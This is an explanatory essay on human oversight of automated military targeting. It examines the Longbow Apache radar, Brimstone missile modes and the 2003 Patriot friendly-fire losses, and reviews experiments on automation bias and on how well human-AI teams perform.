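The crew of an older Apache had to find each target and hold a laser on it until the missile arrived, often in view of the enemy. The Longbow version carries its radar on a mast above the rotor. GAO's *Longbow Apache Helicopter* (1991), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, explains how the Army meant to use it. The helicopter hides behind a hill with only the radar exposed. The radar scans the battlefield once, and the software classifies and ranks both moving and stationary objects. The pilot selects targets from a display and can launch several missiles without leaving cover. Each missile flies to its target without further action from the pilot, so the pilot has to stop an attack before launch.

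Northrop Grumman, one of the radar's makers, says on its page *AN/APG-78 Longbow Fire Control Radar* that the radar can classify up to 256 objects at a time and that the system shows the crew the top 16 to evaluate and, if they wish, attack. The software may therefore have set aside 240 objects before anyone looks at the display. The crew decides whether to attack, but they are likely to notice an object ranked seventeenth only if they come across it some other way.

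It is much harder to establish how often the labels are right. GAO's *Longbow Apache Helicopter* (1995) reports that in some tests the radar had misidentified targets and failed to detect others. Engineers had struggled to write software for different terrains, a weakness that Shaya measured three decades later in a different kind of radar with far newer software. Pentagon officials were also still concerned about stationary targets, which are harder to pick out from their surroundings than moving ones. The programme manager said the system had done so well that the Army ended its operational testing early, but a test official was unhappy that some trials against combined countermeasures might never take place. The test results were secret.

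*AH-64D Longbow Apache*, the fiscal year 1997 entry from the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), reports that a company of Longbows and a company of older Apaches each fought mock battles in 1995 against a battalion with strong air defences. The Longbows destroyed more and survived better, and in separate firing trials they hit targets through obscuration that had stopped the older helicopters. This is augmentation in Ciancarini and Pareschi's terms, because crews did better with the machine than without it. The results are weaker evidence about the labels, because most of the vehicles on the radar in a mock battle against a battalion were presumably fair targets, and a high value of b would have hidden many mistakes.

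The Longbow automatically selects a firing mode for its missile, but the crews in those battles also frequently overrode that choice so they could shoot from behind cover. DOT&E called this a powerful survival technique, but nobody had tried it with live missiles. The Army then ran simulations and test firings. According to DOT&E's *Longbow Hellfire*, these showed that the missile's chance of finding its target when fired this way depended on the range, the target's motion and the time between locating the target and firing.

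The centaur model requires the crew to think before they fire, but the time they spend thinking may make the missile less likely to find the vehicle they chose.

Hiding behind cover also limits what the crew can see. The Apache's cameras are in its nose, so a helicopter that shows only its radar above a hill cannot point them at the target. The crew are safest in this position, but they have only the radar's processed picture to go on. In Garamone (1999), *Fixes Touted to Combat Friendly Fire Casualties*, Army Major Bill McKean said of American weapons in general that they could kill at ranges where soldiers could not tell friend from foe. Friendly fire had caused about 17 percent of American casualties in the 1991 Gulf War.

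Later upgrades have narrowed this gap but not closed it. DOT&E reported for 2019 that a new daylight camera let crews positively identify targets from farther away. Video from an uncrewed aircraft could in principle let a hidden crew see over the hill, but the same report found that immature interfaces and procedures limited how well crews could work with these aircraft. For 2017, DOT&E reported that the Apache's sight and radar occasionally passed wrong target speeds to a newer missile without alerting the gunner, who could have approved the right vehicle without knowing about the error.

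A Longbow crew has some control over how long it takes to decide, because a helicopter, unlike a jet, can wait behind a hill. In 1991 the Army kept the time that targeting takes secret, among other details. The division of labour between crew and machine seems to have changed little since then. *Unmatched Force-Multiplier* (2025), from Lockheed Martin, the radar's other maker, still describes a system that automatically detects, classifies and prioritises targets for the aircrew.

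### Brimstone and the search area

Brimstone was conceived during the Cold War. According to the British specialist site Think Defence, RAF planners expected to face far more Warsaw Pact tanks than they could handle, with no time to replace lost aircraft and crews. They wanted a missile that a crew could release from a distance and that would then find tanks by itself. Brimstone entered service in March 2005, long after the Warsaw Pact had dissolved.

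In the original radar mode, the pilot enters the coordinates of a search area and the points at which the missile should start and stop searching. A late starting point lets it pass over friendly troops before it begins searching for targets. The pilot also sets a distance at which the missile will destroy itself. After launch the aircraft can turn for home. When the missile reaches the area, its radar scans the ground and its software compares the echoes with a stored library to tell a tank from a truck, a building or a tree. A crew can send up to 12 missiles into one area, each programmed to search for a different set of targets.

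The crew judges the area before launch, but the missile chooses the individual vehicle, and no human sees that vehicle as the missile closes in. Think Defence gives the missile's first version a published range of 8 kilometres and a top speed of Mach 1.8, although the true range is secret. Covering that distance would take at least 13 seconds, during which the crew must rely on their earlier judgment of the area.

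With the same cockpit setting, Brimstone could be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on what the crew knew when they fired it. If they had watched a column of tanks and fired at it, they had selected a group of targets, and the missile was semi-autonomous. If they knew only that enemy armour was probably somewhere in the area, the missile selected the targets itself and was autonomous.

The published trials are encouraging but don't establish how well the missile distinguishes targets from other objects. In California in October 2005, 30 of 31 missiles hit their targets, which included tanks and armoured personnel carriers. But the crews had designated those targets by eye or with a targeting pod, so the result mainly shows that Brimstone can hit targets that crews have designated. The manufacturer, MBDA, reports that in a later sea trial a salvo in radar mode destroyed three small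 boats inside a set area and left nearby neutral vessels undamaged. This trial is more relevant, but it was a single demonstration and MBDA's account is not independent.

### What Afghanistan changed

The RAF was not facing columns of tanks in Afghanistan. A pickup truck there might carry fighters or a family, and a library of vehicle types does not help distinguish the two. In 2007, according to the Washington think tank CSIS, the RAF issued an urgent requirement for a Brimstone with a laser seeker and improved software. A person in an aircraft or on the ground points a laser at one object, and the missile homes in on the reflection. The new version flew its first operational sortie in December 2008. Giving a person the choice of target was fairly cheap, as the new version cost about £10 million to develop, compared with £370 million for the original missile.

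Think Defence attributes the change largely to the rules of engagement. It says British forces lacked a small precision weapon with "a man in the loop to satisfy stringent rules of engagement". *Brimstone* (2018), a datasheet from the manufacturer, MBDA, similarly advertises an operator-in-the-loop capability "to meet restrictive rules of engagement".

Official statements are less specific. In a Commons debate on uncrewed aircraft, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Debate* (2012), the defence minister Philip Dunne said that British rules of engagement were clearly defined and informed by legal opinion. He also told MPs, in remarks collected in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Debates between Anas Sarwar and Philip Dunne*, that the government does not publish the rules because doing so could endanger operations. These statements are consistent with the explanation that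 the specialists and the manufacturer give, but they don't confirm that a particular rule barred the radar mode in Afghanistan.

The rules of engagement were probably only one of several reasons for wanting a laser. Hawser's *Fire and Brimstone* traces the urgent requirement to the need for a missile accurate enough to use in confined or urban areas. An RAF officer who flew the first sortie was pleased that his aircraft could now engage people, buildings and fast-moving vehicles. The original missile's library was for vehicles, so a crew would have needed the laser to hit a particular house even under very permissive rules. Crews released 68 Brimstones during the whole Afghan operation, according to a ministerial answer in UKPOL's *Douglas Chapman* (2015).

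Some time after the upgrade, Flight International reported that most British Brimstones still had the original radar seeker. These older missiles first saw combat in Libya on 15 September 2011, when two Tornado jets fired 22 of them at a large concentration of government armoured vehicles near Sebha, about 400 miles south of Tripoli. The coalition had already found the vehicles, and one aircraft launched 12 missiles in a single salvo. Two months earlier, a single missile of the newer type had destroyed a tank hidden in an alley in a Libyan town without damaging the buildings around it.

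Today's Brimstone can attack a target that a person has picked out or find one itself. MBDA's *2023 BRIMSTONE datasheet* lists laser guidance for static targets that reflect little radar, laser and radar together for fast vehicles in cluttered surroundings, and a fire-and-forget mode. In October 2026 the Ministry of Defence said that clearances were in place to use the latest version on Protector, the RAF's new armed drone. The crew who select the mode, and the commanders whose orders bind them, therefore decide whether a person picks out the individual target.

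### Choosing from a list, setting an area or marking one object

In each of these arrangements, the human affects a different part of the formula from the worked example. A Longbow crew affects r by rejecting the software's false cues, which is hardest when the helicopter is behind a hill.

A crew using Brimstone's radar mode changes b by choosing where the missile searches. With the same invented error rates and no reviewer, more than 99 percent of the software's picks would be tanks in an area with 90 tanks and 10 other vehicles. In the district with 2 launchers among 1,000 vehicles, only 8 percent would be launchers. The armour near Sebha was much closer to the first case. Choosing an area can therefore be a real exercise of judgment, sometimes more effective than glancing at 16 symbols. But the choice depends on knowing who else is there, and the crew can't correct it after launch.

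With the laser, a person identifies the object before any recognition software is involved, so most misidentifications will be human errors, like the mistaken attack on the hospital in Afghanistan in 2015. The person also keeps some control during the flight. If a bus pulls up beside the target, whoever holds the beam can try to steer the missile onto empty ground, much as the crew over Serbia steered their weapon into a field. In radar mode, the bus's safety depends on the missile's library and on limits the pilot set before the bus arrived.

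## The Patriot missile's shooting down of friendly aircraft in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operating the Patriot, a ground-based air defence system, shot down two friendly jets and killed the three people aboard. Between the two losses, an American pilot fired on a Patriot radar. The software had mistaken a jet for a missile before the first loss and reported a missile that did not exist before the second. Both launches depended on final approval, the human decision required before any weapon is released, but this step did not protect either aircraft.

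### Semi-automatic and automatic

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station, where software classifies the objects that the radar tracks. In semi-automatic mode an operator is in the loop and must approve each launch, while in automatic mode the operator is only on the loop, supervising the system and able to stop it from firing. The crew can also abort a missile in flight.

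John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the system's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once a person authorized it, Safeguard's computer ran the battle. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where air traffic is denser and harder to identify, and its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement.

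When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews to leave the automatic mode off. Crews began using the mode in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles came in too fast for people to handle each step. The Army came out of that war very pleased with Patriot and, in Hawley's view, far too trusting of the automatic mode. It then reduced the training and experience of its crews. Hawley had warned against this in an unpublished 1992 paper. After the 2003 losses, a technical specialist from the Army's investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

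### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF board of inquiry, a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The system sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) signal, a coded challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and both airmen in the Tornado died instantly.

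According to Scharre, the battery was in a mode that required human approval for every shot, so the operator could have refused. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, and the board found that the crew had followed these rules.

The Patriot system misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because its criteria were very broad, covering the many such missiles available around the world. The Tornado's flight profile met those criteria as it began its descent. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Separately, the Tornado didn't reply to the IFF challenge because its IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. Ground crew had checked the IFF before engine start and found it working, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the mission.

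The Patriot software labelled the aircraft hostile partly because it had not sent an IFF reply, so when the crew relied on both the label and the missing reply, they were to some extent counting the same evidence twice. The aircrew over Serbia in 1999 had a camera picture that was independent of their coordinates. The closest equivalent for the Patriot crew would have been a wider picture of the air traffic, but their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a fuller picture would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

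The crew could also have waited, and the board concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. Waiting would also have seemed reckless to anyone who believed the symbol, because it showed a missile heading toward them.

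### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the radar with a missile. Nobody was hurt. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reports that the battery was mistaken for an enemy missile site. A radar lock warns a pilot of danger but doesn't prove that the radar belongs to the enemy. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, says that pilots already feared flying near Patriots because the radars so often locked on to them.

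After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had also ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to ready status. Hawley says the commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before any shot.

On 2 April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile. The track was false, and investigators later attributed it to electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing* explains that when Patriot radars close to each other tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could produce such "ghost tracks". The tactical director at battalion level gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The director either didn't know what the order would do or had forgotten under pressure.

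Hawley believes that the missile's own seeker searched for the ballistic missile, found nothing and picked up a nearby Navy F/A-18C. Scharre writes that the Army's investigators could not explain why the missile hit the jet. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Register (2004) reports that two Patriots hit his aircraft and killed him instantly.

Nothing could launch without the director's order, so a human formally gave final approval, but the director did not know that the order was an approval. The commanders never took their second look because nobody realised that this was the moment for it. Once the launchers were ready, people were only on the loop and could do nothing except abort the missile in flight. Hawley doesn't say how long they had, but he notes that engagements of ballistic missiles are often too short even for a request to higher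 command.

An Army board decided that there had been enough evidence to abort, and it recommended a reprimand for the director. Hawley calls this judgment hindsight. The shootdowns also weaken the claim that a human in the loop makes it clear who is responsible, because the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed its rules, and the officer facing a reprimand for shooting down the F/A-18 had not meant to fire.

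### Crews who trusted the machine

Hawley blames the losses largely on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The Army had taught its crews to trust the system and drilled them in set procedures, but had given them little practice in deciding what to do when the system was wrong. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever the official rules about human control. Staying attentive is also difficult. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the laboratory's help after the losses, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

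Trusting Patriot's software was very risky because enemy missiles were rare compared with friendly aircraft. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot crews faced nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. In the terms of the rocket launcher example, b, the share of objects that are real targets, was very small. If the software had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were of friendly aircraft.

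The same trust also helped crews stop real missiles. They engaged all nine missiles, at least eight successfully, and none caused damage. The Defense Science Board accepts that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system. Hawley agrees, and warns that crews who trust the machine too little can be overwhelmed.

*Machine Failing* argues that more experienced crews would probably not have made much difference, because the IFF problems left them too little time and information to overrule the system. It puts more of the blame on the way the Army bought its software. Raytheon, the main contractor, built Patriot's upgrades to a specification, and users could test them properly only when it was too late to change the basic design. Tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the problem was neither fixed nor covered in training.

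This argument only partly fits the Tornado case. The Patriot crew did lack information, but a short delay would probably have corrected the label, and different training might have led them to wait. In the F/A-18 case, the director needed to know only that "ready" meant "fire", and could have learned this from training or a clear warning on the display.

### Whether people kept the losses down

Scharre agrees that the operators trusted the system too much, but thinks their presence prevented something worse. People regained control after each mistake, whereas a Patriot that nobody could watch or stop might have kept shooting at friendly aircraft. Although the false missile track was a rare event, a wrong label combined with a silent IFF could easily have happened again, and Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training.

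The argument is plausible, but it was mostly commanders who limited the damage, not the crews approving the shots. Patriot cannot detect that it has hit a friendly aircraft, so commanders had to learn of the Tornado's loss and change the orders for the whole force. Their first change didn't prevent the second loss ten days later. Correcting mistakes this slowly works if they are days apart. If several aircraft with faulty IFF had flown past several batteries in one night, more crews might have fired before anyone understood the problem.

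It is also hard to know how many aircraft a fully autonomous Patriot would have shot down. There were about 60 batteries in the war and, by the Defense Science Board's estimate, millions of occasions when one could have observed a friendly aircraft. Only two led to a loss. Human caution may explain part of this, but the conditions for a mistake may also have been very rare. A fully autonomous system could also have a built-in limit, such as a lock after each launch that only a person can release. That would preserve some of the protection Scharre has in mind without a human approving the first shot.

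### What changed afterwards

After the second loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission for each shot. In Hawley's view, this effectively took Patriot out of the war, since a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a crew to ask for permission. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the effect of the restriction on missile defence is unknown. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

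Other remedies aimed to give crews better evidence. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It called for a repair, safe corridors for returning aircraft, and better sharing of information between air defence systems. It also wanted new software, displays and training to give operators more control over the battery. In Britain, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn of every kind of IFF failure. A test after take-off might well have caught the fault in March 2003. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations.

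The Army added more oversight of decisions to fire and put incidents like those of 2003 into its training. It now teaches crews to question the system's labels. Scharre wrote in 2016 that the problems had been corrected, but Hawley, who knows the system much better, was less satisfied a year later. He wrote that training was not much longer than before and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Similar incidents still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events did not follow the script. He gives no error rates, so it is unclear how much the changes have helped.

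### Later losses

On 22 December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had recently attacked with drones and anti-ship missiles, FlightGlobal's *US Navy Super Hornet shot down over Red Sea* reports. Both aviators ejected and survived. The Navy's investigation found that the cruiser's crew had mistaken the jet for a threat and fired in self-defence, according to *US Navy releases reports on operational mishaps involving USS Truman* (Mishra, 2025). It cited a lack of joint training with the carrier group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, which presumably means that nobody challenged the mistake firmly enough. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) adds that failed equipment contributed.

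These causes are very similar to those of 2003, although the weapon was different. The investigation also recorded a near miss of a second friendly aircraft. This is a problem for Scharre's argument, because a crew that has misread the situation may repeat its mistake before anyone corrects it.

More friendly aircraft have been shot down in the 2026 war with Iran, but the losses provide little evidence about human approval. On 2 March, CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, announced in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American F-15E jets during Iranian air, missile and drone attacks. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM did not specify the weapon or who had approved its use, and said the cause was under investigation. The three losses would count against Scharre's argument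 if a person approved each shot, but would support it if the weapon fired automatically.

An American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. CENTCOM's preliminary assessment, quoted in CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*, attributes the loss to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", so, unlike in the Patriot shootdowns, no ground-based system was responsible. The full investigation is still under way.

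## Experiments on how people use machine cues and approve machine choices

Investigators could reconstruct what the Patriot crews did in 2003, but they could not rerun either night with a different display or a warier crew. Experimenters can come closer by giving people an imperfect aid, choosing in advance when it will be wrong, and counting how many of its errors the people catch. Such experiments can measure r, the share of false cues that the reviewer accepts, which had an assumed value in the example with 20 launchers among 1,000 vehicles.

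*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two forms of automation bias. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as the crew that shot down the Tornado did. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. People can also reject a machine's good advice, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues count the Vincennes among the fatal cases of this aversion because, by their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected its report.

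### A correct cue can hide a more important target

Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, tested how cueing a target affects people's attention to the rest of the scene. Sixteen people, half of them Army personnel, sat in a room whose walls showed hilly terrain and searched for tanks, soldiers and land mines. A simulated helmet display pointed an arrow at every tank and half the mines, but never at a soldier. One trial in ten also contained a nuclear device, placed close to a tank or a soldier. The experimenters made the device stand out from the background more than the other targets did and told participants that reporting it took precedence.

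The cues were always right, and people found cued mines much faster than uncued ones. They also found nearly all the tanks and soldiers. But even correct cues can do harm, since people found the nuclear device only 53 percent of the time when it was near a cued tank, compared with 72 percent when it was near an uncued soldier.

Each trial ended once the person reported one object, which may explain part of the gap. A person led straight to a tank by the arrow had less time to find anything else. Tanks and soldiers also look different, so the cue may not account for the whole gap. Still, a crew that goes straight to the first vehicle on a ranked list cuts its search short in much the same way.

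In a second experiment, reported in *Display signaling in augmented reality*, Yeh and Wickens (2001) had 16 military personnel fly a simulated uncrewed aircraft and look for camouflaged targets. The cues were right either every time or 75 percent of the time. Cues again helped people find the targets they expected and drew their attention away from unexpected ones. Both effects were weaker when the cues were less reliable. When the cues were reliable, more realistic imagery made people rely on them more.

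Better software may not solve this problem. Higher accuracy makes each cue more useful, but it may also make the crew less likely to notice a launcher that the software missed or a bus that is not one of its targets. Both reviewers in the worked example looked only at cues, so neither could find the two missed launchers. Yeh and Wickens's results suggest that even a crew free to look at the whole scene would often miss them.

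### Describing a target or recommending an attack

In 1990, Crocoll and Coury used a simulated air defence task to compare two kinds of decision aid. Some participants received the aircraft's status (friendly or hostile), some received a recommendation on whether to engage, and some received both. The kind of aid made little difference when the information was correct, but when it was wrong, performance suffered more among participants who had received only recommendations than among those who had received only the status.

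One plausible reason is that a false status report still leaves the operator to work out what to do, while a recommendation supplies an answer. An operator told that an aircraft is "hostile" has to consider what it is doing before deciding to fire, and may notice that it is climbing along an airline route.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found a similar pattern in 2007 in a targeting task, in which 18 participants matched friendly units to enemy targets under time pressure. One version of the aid organised the relevant information, and three others also ranked or recommended choices. Participants worked faster with correct automation than by hand. When the aid was right 80 percent of the time, its errors reduced accuracy more in the three versions that ranked or recommended choices than in the one that only organised information. When it was right only 60 percent of the time, its errors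 reduced accuracy in every version.

So plain information loses its advantage if it is often wrong, even when a human makes the decision. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado received what was in effect a status report that an anti-radiation missile was heading for them, and the decision to fire followed almost automatically.

Professional experience doesn't remove the problem either. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO)*, studied controllers detecting aircraft on conflicting courses. They detected conflicts better and sooner with a reliable aid than manually, but their performance fell significantly when the aid was imperfect. Aids that missed conflicts reduced performance more than aids that raised false alarms, though this was only a marginal trend. That would fit the cueing experiments, since a person can check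 a false alarm but gets no prompt to look for a miss.

### Consent and veto

Experimenters can also vary whether a human is in the loop or on the loop. In 2002 Ruff, Narayanan and Draper had 12 people supervise one, two or four simulated uncrewed aircraft searching for targets. The participants worked in three ways: controlling the aircraft by hand, approving each action the software proposed, or letting the software act unless they objected. The software's advice was always right for some participants and right 95 percent of the time for others, and nobody told them which.

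Requiring consent led to clearly better performance than either manual control or the veto. The participants' ratings of workload, awareness and trust were less consistent, varying with the number of aircraft and the accuracy of the advice. The study had only 12 participants, and at most one proposal in 20 contained an error, so it is weak evidence on how well people catch mistakes. It is better evidence that asking for consent need not slow a small team of aircraft enough to cancel the benefit of automation.

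Apart from the experiment, another reason to prefer consent to a veto is that when the system needs consent, inattention stops the attack. Under a veto, the attack goes ahead whether the operator has checked the target or is looking at another screen. Stopping is clearly the safer way to fail for a strike on a truck near a village, but it may not be when defending a base under mortar fire.

The experiment also doesn't show what happens with forty aircraft or four hundred proposals a day. At some point operators would start to approve proposals without reading them, and requiring their consent would then differ from allowing them a veto mainly in how often they press a button.

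### Ten aircraft and a second opinion

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), 9,000 adults in nine countries played the role of someone identifying military aircraft. They learned which wing and tail features distinguished friendly aircraft from enemy ones, and practised five times with feedback. They then completed ten rounds in which the aircraft were partly hidden and the time limit was 10 or 7 seconds. After each answer, most respondents received a second opinion and could change their answer. The opinion came from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. Whatever the description, the experimenters made the opinion right or wrong at random, so every adviser was right about half the time.

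People least familiar with AI had a 20 percent chance of switching their answer after receiving the algorithm's input. The figure was 25 percent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. If this is right, a short introductory course could lead an operator to trust AI more than no course would.

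The curve is suggestive, but it includes every switch, even those from a wrong answer to a right one. Its upper end is also based on few real experts, since only 25 respondents answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly. The task was also hard, and people got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than a coin toss. People who can't tell the aircraft apart have little to lose by taking advice, and those who got no practice rounds right switched after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect score.

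Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 respondents from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. They measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the algorithm's advice against the visible features. Cadets followed the advice in switching to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the civilians. In trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, after adjusting for practice scores, AI background, age and sex.

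The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. It hardly mattered whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm. The description was worthless in the experiment, but an officer ought to respond to it if the testing is real.

These results count against the idea that military people are especially prone to automation bias, and they fit Hawley's view that training matters. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't establish that West Point's training caused the difference. The civilians took the survey three years earlier, before AI chatbots were in common use. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 percent of practice answers right compared with the civilians' 52 percent, although the estimates were adjusted for this. And taking a 12-minute survey for a little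 course credit is very different from being in a Patriot crew with a minute to respond to a missile symbol coming at them.

The paper also reports that cadets were no better than civilians at accepting good advice, with algorithm aversion in 44.4 percent of trials for cadets and 45.1 percent for civilians. It concludes that both groups were far more likely to reject correct advice than to follow wrong advice. The aversion rate is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the person's first answer. The advice was right or wrong at random, so it should have contradicted the cadets in about 260 of the roughly 520 easy rounds in which they received AI advice, but the percentage is calculated from 516 rounds. If these include rounds in which the person and the algorithm already agreed, many of the supposed rejections came from people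 who had the right answer and kept it. The counts of automation bias don't have this problem, because people can switch to a wrong answer only if they first gave the right one.

### Whether the team beats its better member

None of these experiments shows whether the software would have done better without the person. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. A g of 0.5 counts as a medium-sized effect.

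The teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better partner working alone (g = −0.23). In Ciancarini and Pareschi's terms, this was augmentation without synergy. The losses were in decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, as they do when approving or rejecting a target.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people were better, the team outperformed both (g = 0.46), but where the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One group of researchers used the same set-up for three tasks, two of which show this difference. In recognising birds, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 81 percent and the team 90 percent. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73 percent of the time, but people were right only 55 percent of the time and the team 69 percent.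 Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the machine.

This makes it hard to defend human approval as a way of correcting the software's labels. If the software is better than a person at telling a launcher from a drilling rig, a person who reviews each label will on average make the labels worse. If the aircraft has moved to unfamiliar terrain, where Shaya's network did badly, the person may be better than the software and the review could be very valuable, but the display would look the same in both cases.

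The averages also give every mistake equal weight. A reviewer who wrongly rejects five strikes on launchers but stops one on a hospital lowers the team's accuracy, yet few people would want to remove that reviewer.

In more than 95 percent of the human-AI systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its input first and a person made the final decision. This closely resembles final approval, and is much less like the division of labour in the centaur model, where each side does the parts it is better at. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive but far too uncertain to show a benefit.

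Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. The new analysis covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first set. Teams again outperformed people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, teams again did worse than the better of the two working alone, by somewhat more than before (g = −0.35), so the problem has persisted with more capable AI.

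In the newer analysis, teams in which people and AI handled different parts of a task did better, whether compared with people alone or with the better partner. These comparisons are exploratory, and studies that divide the work may differ from the others in other ways. But they suggest giving the person at the screen a question that the software hasn't already answered. An officer can add information by checking who is in the nearest houses, but may only add noise by judging again whether the same radar return is a launcher.

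### Four designs for final approval

Showing the evidence along with the verdict has the best experimental support of the changes designers might make to the approval step. Crocoll and Coury's results favour it, and Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman likewise concluded that designers who can't guarantee a fully reliable decision aid should let users inspect the underlying data. For the truck at the edge of the village, the screen would show the infrared picture, its age and the nearby houses beside the label "launcher, 90 percent". A further change, which is only a proposal, would be to mark which pieces of evidence are independent, since the Patriot crew in effect counted the missing IFF reply twice.

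Evidence is different from an explanation that the software generates for its own choice. The 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations had no significant effect. The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues partly overturns that finding, since it linked explanations to larger gains over people working alone. However, it reports no such link when teams are compared with the better partner, human or machine, working alone. A persuasive explanation can also raise a person's score simply by getting them to follow a good machine more often, and it would be just as persuasive when the machine was wrong.

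Displaying an AI's confidence is popular, but it had no significant effect in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined in 2024. Aviation researchers have studied a related idea, likelihood alerting, in which an alarm indicates how probable the danger is. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, a study of imperfect cockpit traffic alerts, concludes that its possible benefits need more research. People respond to reliability, as the military searchers did when a quarter of their cues were wrong and the cadets did when they read about testing. But a displayed confidence figure is useful only if it falls when the software faces cases it can't judge reliably, and a recogniser's score may stay high for an unfamiliar drilling rig.

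Horowitz, Kahn and Samotin had people judge first and then see the advice in their aircraft experiments. They did not test the effect of this order, because no group saw the advice before answering. Cadets followed wrong advice at a low rate, perhaps partly because they had already committed to an answer, but the same commitment could make people keep a wrong first answer. Judging first also requires raw evidence that a person can read and enough time to read it. A Longbow crew behind a hill has only the radar's symbols, and a C-RAM operator has only seconds. The order would suit a planned strike much better, because an analyst could write down what is in the image before the software's label appears.

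The last idea is to insert known false cues among the real ones and record how many the operator approves. Researchers do this routinely, and Ruff and colleagues used errors of this kind to measure their operators' vigilance, but its use as a permanent check on people who approve real strikes is only a proposal. Airport security already uses a similar check, in which software adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices.

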